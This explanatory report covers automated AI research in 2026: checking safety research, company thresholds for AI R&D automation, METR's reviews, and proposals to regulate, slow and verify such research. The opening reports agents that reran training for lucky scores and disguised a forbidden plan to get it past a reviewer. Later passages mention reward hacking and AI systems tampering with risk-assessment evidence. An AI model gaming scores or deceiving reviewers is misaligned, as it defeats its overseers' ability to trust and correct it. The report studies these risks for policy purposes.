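A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In most of them the agent had rerun the same training in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight it had tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer by disguising it. None of the 39 became a reported result. The paper version's narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), describes the finding better, because the study shows that agents can reduce problems that people already know how to measure.

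### Why safety work without a score is harder

Much of the most important safety work has no such measure. Researchers want to know whether a model is hiding what it knows, whether it would behave differently with more power, and whether their tests would reveal either. A wrong answer to these questions may look exactly like a right one for a long time. A timer can check an agent's claim to have made a training program faster, but a false claim to have made a model trustworthy may go undetected until the model has the opportunity to do serious harm.

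*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated alignment research could go wrong even if no AI system tries to sabotage it. Automated researchers might fail to find a way to align the next model, but people would at least know about the failure. The more worrying possibility is that the research looks convincing but contains an error that neither the agents nor the people notice, so people go ahead, confident that the research has succeeded.

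More reviewers help only if they make different mistakes. Three reviewers who each miss a flaw one time in ten will all miss it one time in a thousand if their errors are independent. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all three could miss it one time in ten. Human reviewers share blind spots too, but they differ in training and experience.

Safety research might also fall behind capabilities because its feedback is slower. Each method in the August study took about half an hour of training to test, but Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out that more dangerous problems may appear only during days of agent work. They also note that agents can't work on a problem nobody has thought to measure.

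Automating safety research could still be worthwhile if agents did only part of it. Wen and colleagues want to give agents the problems where results can be scored, so that people can spend their time on the rest. They found that understanding and checking the agents' methods took far less time than inventing them would have, and the agents' logs recorded the failures that published papers usually leave out. People would then mainly have to design good tests. Some improvements may also come without anyone asking for them, as when reward hacking fell in AIDE², the research agent that rewrote its own harness.

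Wen and colleagues also suggest that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision could help with problems that have no score, since a weak but trusted supervisor could then train a stronger researcher to work on them. This is the most ambitious part of the hopeful case, and the April experiment gives it only limited support. In that experiment, the researchers knew the correct answers, so they could measure how much of the gap each method had recovered. With a model better than any available judge, nobody would have those answers, and people would have to trust that a method that worked on smaller models still works. Wen and colleagues expect that agents rewarded only for results will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify.

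The sceptics' argument is strong against a complete handover, but much weaker against using agents on well-measured problems. Whether automated safety research can keep up depends on the tests. Agents can do much of the rest if people keep turning vague worries into good tests, but if capabilities advance faster than people can design those tests, agents will be working on outdated problems.

### Why the risk is low now

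In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. METR assessed this rating in October in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the rating was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

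METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples omitted from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Limited capability is a good reason to think that today's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but it won't hold for their successors if automated research removes those limits, as it is meant to. The more that research succeeds, the more safety will depend on alignment training and monitoring, which METR found less convincing.

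## Using automated research as a point of control

Safety work may not keep up with automated research, so another option is to control the research itself. Building frontier models takes so many chips that only a few companies do it. If most growth in AI capabilities came from automated research inside those companies, a government could measure, slow or stop one process at a handful of sites. That would be much easier than dealing with every use of AI afterwards.

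This control would be incomplete because new chips raise capabilities even without new research, and other developers soon catch up. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 analysis that put open models, which anyone can download, about four months behind the best closed ones. A limit on the leading companies would therefore mostly delay progress, unless it also covered the companies behind them.

### Where Anthropic and OpenAI draw the line

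The leading companies have already written limits for themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, sets a threshold for automated AI research. The company reaches it if its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a cost within a factor of five, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably results from automating the research.

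Dramatic acceleration has two conditions. First, Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in its models' overall capabilities, compared with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three model generations. Second, it must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

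Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a baseline year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold, for a combined gain of 9 times. At double the rate, one year would bring two years of progress, or a gain of $9^2 = 81$ times. If the company's compute still grew only threefold that year, its algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is equal to three ordinary years of algorithmic progress.

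Once it reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious research on protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers, log all critical development work, and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. It will also test its models' alignment systematically, try to get better than outside bounty hunters at defeating its own safeguards, and publish the findings with at least one external review. None of these measures commits Anthropic to slowing development.

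The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry. A developer at this threshold should be able to argue convincingly that neither state-backed thieves nor its own insiders, up to the chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also show that the models are unlikely to cause one by themselves. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations "unilaterally", and promises to follow them only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

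An earlier version of the policy was stricter. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company had pledged to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. One executive said the company relaxed the policy partly because it made little sense to bind itself alone if competitors were racing ahead.

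OpenAI set its limits in its Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, a model rated High for self-improvement if it helped OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. OpenAI then had to strengthen its security. The next level, Critical, meant fully automated AI research. A model would reach it either by being a superhuman research agent or by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI was then to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

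OpenAI was rewriting this framework by August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), so its later ratings may use different definitions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has a section on tests for the High level of self-improvement. The card rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High and GPT-6.2 Sol as below High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). It also rates both models as Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI launched them the same day, so a Critical rating doesn't by itself prevent a model's release.

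OpenAI's High threshold, at least as worded in 2025, concerned how much a model helps researchers, while Anthropic's is a doubling of the pace at which its models improve. A model could be an excellent assistant to every researcher and still speed up overall progress by only 20% or 30%. A regulator therefore couldn't use the companies' ratings to judge which was closer to an intelligence explosion.

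### How Anthropic came to cross its threshold

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covered models up to 15 July, put the acceleration below a factor of two and rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blogger's reading of the document, found less conviction behind that rating than before. The company's best task-based tests were no longer informative because its models scored too close to the maximum.

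METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it differed on the threshold, which is meant as an early warning, and found it plausible that the models had already crossed it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. One of Anthropic's own indicators was already at 1.97, so the two organisations were disagreeing about a very small distance from the threshold. METR's more serious complaint was that the public version of Anthropic's report understated the acceleration.

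Cotra read METR's wider assessment the next day and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's position was changing too, as Zinner traced through the documents the company filed to sell shares to the public. On 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it admitted that this had happened before and said that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold.

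Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. The day before, it had written in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model probably didn't meet the threshold by itself. That assessment is compatible with the decision because it was only about one model.

Allowing the company to act on its expectations means it doesn't have to wait for benchmark scores to show an acceleration, by which time the research behind it is already finished. But outsiders can't check those expectations without seeing the forecasts, and Anthropic had METR redact its forecasts for future models. The filing doesn't specify which models these are, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when it expects it.

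Crossing the threshold also had no immediate consequence visible to outsiders. Anthropic told investors that it was "evaluating the implications", and Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of its policy as current. A threshold that a company defines, measures and interprets itself can serve as a warning, but it gives nobody outside the company any control.

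### What outsiders would need to see

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report standard indicators of automated research. Some indicators, such as how a company divides its research spending, would help predict an intelligence explosion. Others, such as the share of research contributions that AI produces and the pace of algorithmic improvement, would help detect its start. Companies would also report how they decide to give AI systems a larger role, how people oversee those systems, and what has gone wrong with them.

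*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, an earlier paper by Alan Chan and four colleagues (March 2026), proposes metrics for this purpose, including the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than staff, how researchers divide their time, and incidents in which AI systems subvert the work.

These indicators are more useful together than separately. If AI's share of the research rises but algorithms improve no faster, something else is probably holding progress back, such as a shortage of chips for experiments. If algorithms also improve faster, the loop is getting stronger. If researchers are also spending less time checking results, the company is losing oversight just when it needs more. Anthropic's figure for the share of work that Claude leads, 26% in August, isn't enough by itself to tell these cases apart.

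Existing laws don't supply this information. Chan and colleagues find that the mandatory frameworks either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify which indicators companies must report. They cite California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

SB 53, passed in 2025, covers what happens inside the companies to some extent. It requires large developers to send the state summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. But a company can write such a summary without disclosing how much of its research is done by AI. The RAISE Act requires developers to report safety incidents promptly, but a doubling in research speed isn't an incident if nothing goes wrong. Under the EU code, developers prepare a safety report on each model before they put it on the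 market, so they may not have to prepare one for a model they only use internally.

When rules apply matters as much as what they cover, because a company can use a model on its own research for months before releasing it, and by then the model may have done much of the work on its successor. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (January 2026), Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper find that it is often unclear whether American and European rules apply to internal systems, that one-off assessments miss later changes to those systems, and that regulators know far less than the companies do.

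Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require independent evaluation of research systems before a company uses them internally, or place auditors inside the company. They compare this with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors at American nuclear plants, and with the office that supervises national banks.

The companies have begun doing something similar voluntarily, as with METR's team at Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The pilot's rules cover disputes, conflicts of interest and when the assessors may publish. A voluntary arrangement can produce evidence that no regulator has, as METR's did, but the company decides whom to admit and can withhold what they find. A legislature has stronger powers, and Mowshowitz backs a proposal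 by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could give lawmakers the full METR report.

The British government is moving more cautiously. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing a system. The institute wants to work out good practice with the industry rather than impose requirements, though that practice could later inform formal standards.

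### Proposals for slowing down

The basic reason to slow automated research, given in AISI's November primer, is that it could outpace people's ability to measure what AI can do, assess the risks and test safeguards. A slower pace helps only if people use the extra time for that work.

Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider allowing a company to continue only if it has adequate safety measures, such as robust monitoring of its automated research. They also suggest limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period and keeping some research systems on networks with no outside connection. Governments could also prepare ways to pause particular research jobs in a data centre, which would be less disruptive than shutting down the whole site.

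A limit on capability growth would need a measure that companies and regulators both trust. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the same kind of data. If the legal limit were two, a company's lawyers and a regulator could each use a reasonable method and reach opposite conclusions about whether the company had exceeded it. Rules about what a company does, such as waiting a fixed time before using a new model, are cruder but much easier to enforce.

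Anthropic is trying out a rule of this kind. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable, according to the commitment quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this an experiment and a first small step towards a speed limit that would prevent full recursive self-improvement. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called for a slowdown in September 2026 and published a second essay on 30 November.

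Häggström considers the offer hopelessly inadequate. If dangerous capabilities were six generations away, the waits would add up to only 12 weeks. The real delay would be shorter still, because Anthropic can continue its research with the previous model. If the new model made research 20% faster than the old one, a 14-day wait would set the company back by about 2.3 days. If it doubled the speed, the setback would be a week.

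But a fixed wait matters more as the loop speeds up. When frontier models are three months apart, 14 days is about 15% of the cycle. If a model could train its successor in a week, a two-week wait would make each round take at least three weeks, unless older models did the work in the meantime. The wait would then put a lower limit on Ord's generation time, however short the training run. To be effective, it would also have to cover harness improvements and repeated post-training, or companies could use those to improve their models without waiting.

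Anthropic has also made a larger sacrifice by delaying work on a new model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's statement that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to gain time to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Amodei adds that no incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. A company that only held back releases could continue automated research at full speed.

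OpenAI had made a similar announcement in August, saying it was slowing the development and release of new models because of security and alignment concerns, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs Emerging*. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* committed the company to building an automated researcher and to finding ways to keep people in the self-improvement loop. Its chief scientist called for international coordination in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026).

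The companies' leaders want legislation as well as voluntary steps. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators with employee-level access, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026).

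Amodei rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing the lead.

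Amodei and Lifland disagree mostly about how long it will take to make very capable AI safe. Amodei writes that US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers kept their pace, between four and nine delays of six weeks would use up that lead. The lead might be long enough if alignment needs a few more months of careful work. Lifland thinks alignment needs many years, which is longer than any American lead, so only an international agreement would provide the time. Amodei's position is weaker than Lifland's if automated safety research turns out to be as hard to check as its critics fear.

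### How to check that research has slowed

Rivals would agree to slow down only if each could tell whether the others were slowing down too. Inspectors could probably detect a very large training run because it occupies a whole cluster for weeks. Automated research is harder to detect because it can run on the same chips, and even the same models, that serve a company's customers.

The amount of computing involved makes this worse. Chan and colleagues roughly estimate that OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers. If so, secretly running the equivalent of 2,000 researchers would take only one ten-thousandth of the company's capacity. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, the share would be one thousandth, which a company could easily hide within ordinary fluctuations in customer demand.

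Experiments are harder to hide than agents. By one estimate, they took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, so an agreement to limit compute for experiments would be easier to verify than one to limit the number of agents. But it would work best if research depends heavily on compute. If agents could make fast progress with a few small experiments, an inspector might see nothing unusual.

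Inspectors would need to know what the chips in a data centre were doing, as well as how many there were. Companies have good reasons to guard that information, since the details of an experiment may be valuable to a competitor. The tools needed to verify an agreement don't yet exist, so Chan and colleagues call for research on verification methods and for closer oversight of data centres that run automated research.

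Anthropic's policy warns that, at this threshold, AI systems might also do much of the research behind a company's risk assessments and be able to manipulate it. The policy therefore recommends very high standards of evidence, including a careful look at whether AI systems could have tampered with the evidence. An inspector who reads the logs with help from the same model that produced them has not made an independent check.

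### Objections to using this control

Many people object that a slowdown helps whoever is least careful. Anthropic makes its commitments conditional for this reason. It argues that if one company stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research at the frontier. This is a good argument against a long pause by a single company. It doesn't rule out short delays, as Anthropic's own six-week delay shows, or a law that binds every company in a country. The objection still applies to foreign rivals until there is an agreement that both sides can verify.

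If every company promises to slow down only once it is confident that the others have, all of them may wait for someone else to begin. A small, visible step, such as delaying a training run, can help start the process, but only if competitors also slow down instead of taking the lead.

Another objection is that gradual acceleration offers no natural place to draw a line. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from recursive self-improvement and which arrangements need stronger safeguards. Any line will be somewhat arbitrary, as speed limits are, but it will be harder to apply because nobody can measure AI research as well as a speedometer measures speed.

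Suppose a capability index normally rises by one point a month, and individual models often score three points above or below the trend for unrelated reasons. If the pace doubles, new models will be only three points above the old trend after three months, which could easily be chance. After six months the gap is fairly clear, but by then the company has made a year's worth of progress at the old pace. If the pace had doubled again in the meantime, the company would have made even more progress during the same delay.

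Earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards would help, and Anthropic suggests that it may be sensible to add some. For example, a company might have to start reporting when AI leads a tenth of its research, admit outside auditors at a third, and seek permission to continue at two-thirds. These shares can also mislead, but a mistake at an early step would do less harm than a mistake at a single threshold that triggered every requirement. The definitions would have to stay fixed, or at least the company couldn't be allowed to change them itself. Anthropic (2026) reworded its own threshold in April and described this as a clarification, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the updated threshold among the policy changes since the previous report.

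A government can abuse the power to pause research. Chan and colleagues give the example of a poorly designed rule that lets a government slow down every company except a favoured one. The government would then gain influence over what might become the most powerful technology in the world. Established companies could also benefit if the rules kept newcomers away from the frontier. The paper has co-authors from OpenAI and Anthropic, though its proposed rules would apply mainly to companies like these.

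Leaving the research alone doesn't avoid this danger, however. Chan and colleagues warn that an intelligence explosion could let one company or state outmanoeuvre every institution meant to restrain it. The safer design would apply published criteria to every company above a certain capability, give the decision to a body that neither the companies nor a single official controls, and let courts review that decision. A power to pause a specific research job for a limited time is also harder to misuse than a general power to shut down a company.

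The last objection is that the pace of research may matter less than what happens afterwards. If slow institutions and adoption set the pace of change, as Kapoor and colleagues argue, governments might prevent more harm by strengthening hospitals, courts and computer networks than by regulating laboratories. Controlling research also does nothing about models already in use.

How far this is true depends on the kind of harm. Chan and colleagues think attack and defence might keep pace in cybersecurity, because AI can speed up both. Biology is different because a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to people one at a time, even if AI speeds up the design of both. Slow adoption protects people only when the harm also has to pass through slow institutions, so it wouldn't protect them from someone who releases a virus.

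Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to control the pace and also prepare for the effects, for example by funding medical countermeasures and writing emergency plans now. The two policies support each other, because a slower loop would give factories, courts and legislatures more time to adjust. But governments need different evidence for each. Expanding vaccine production makes sense whether or not research is accelerating, while a government that orders a company to stop needs to know what is happening inside the company.
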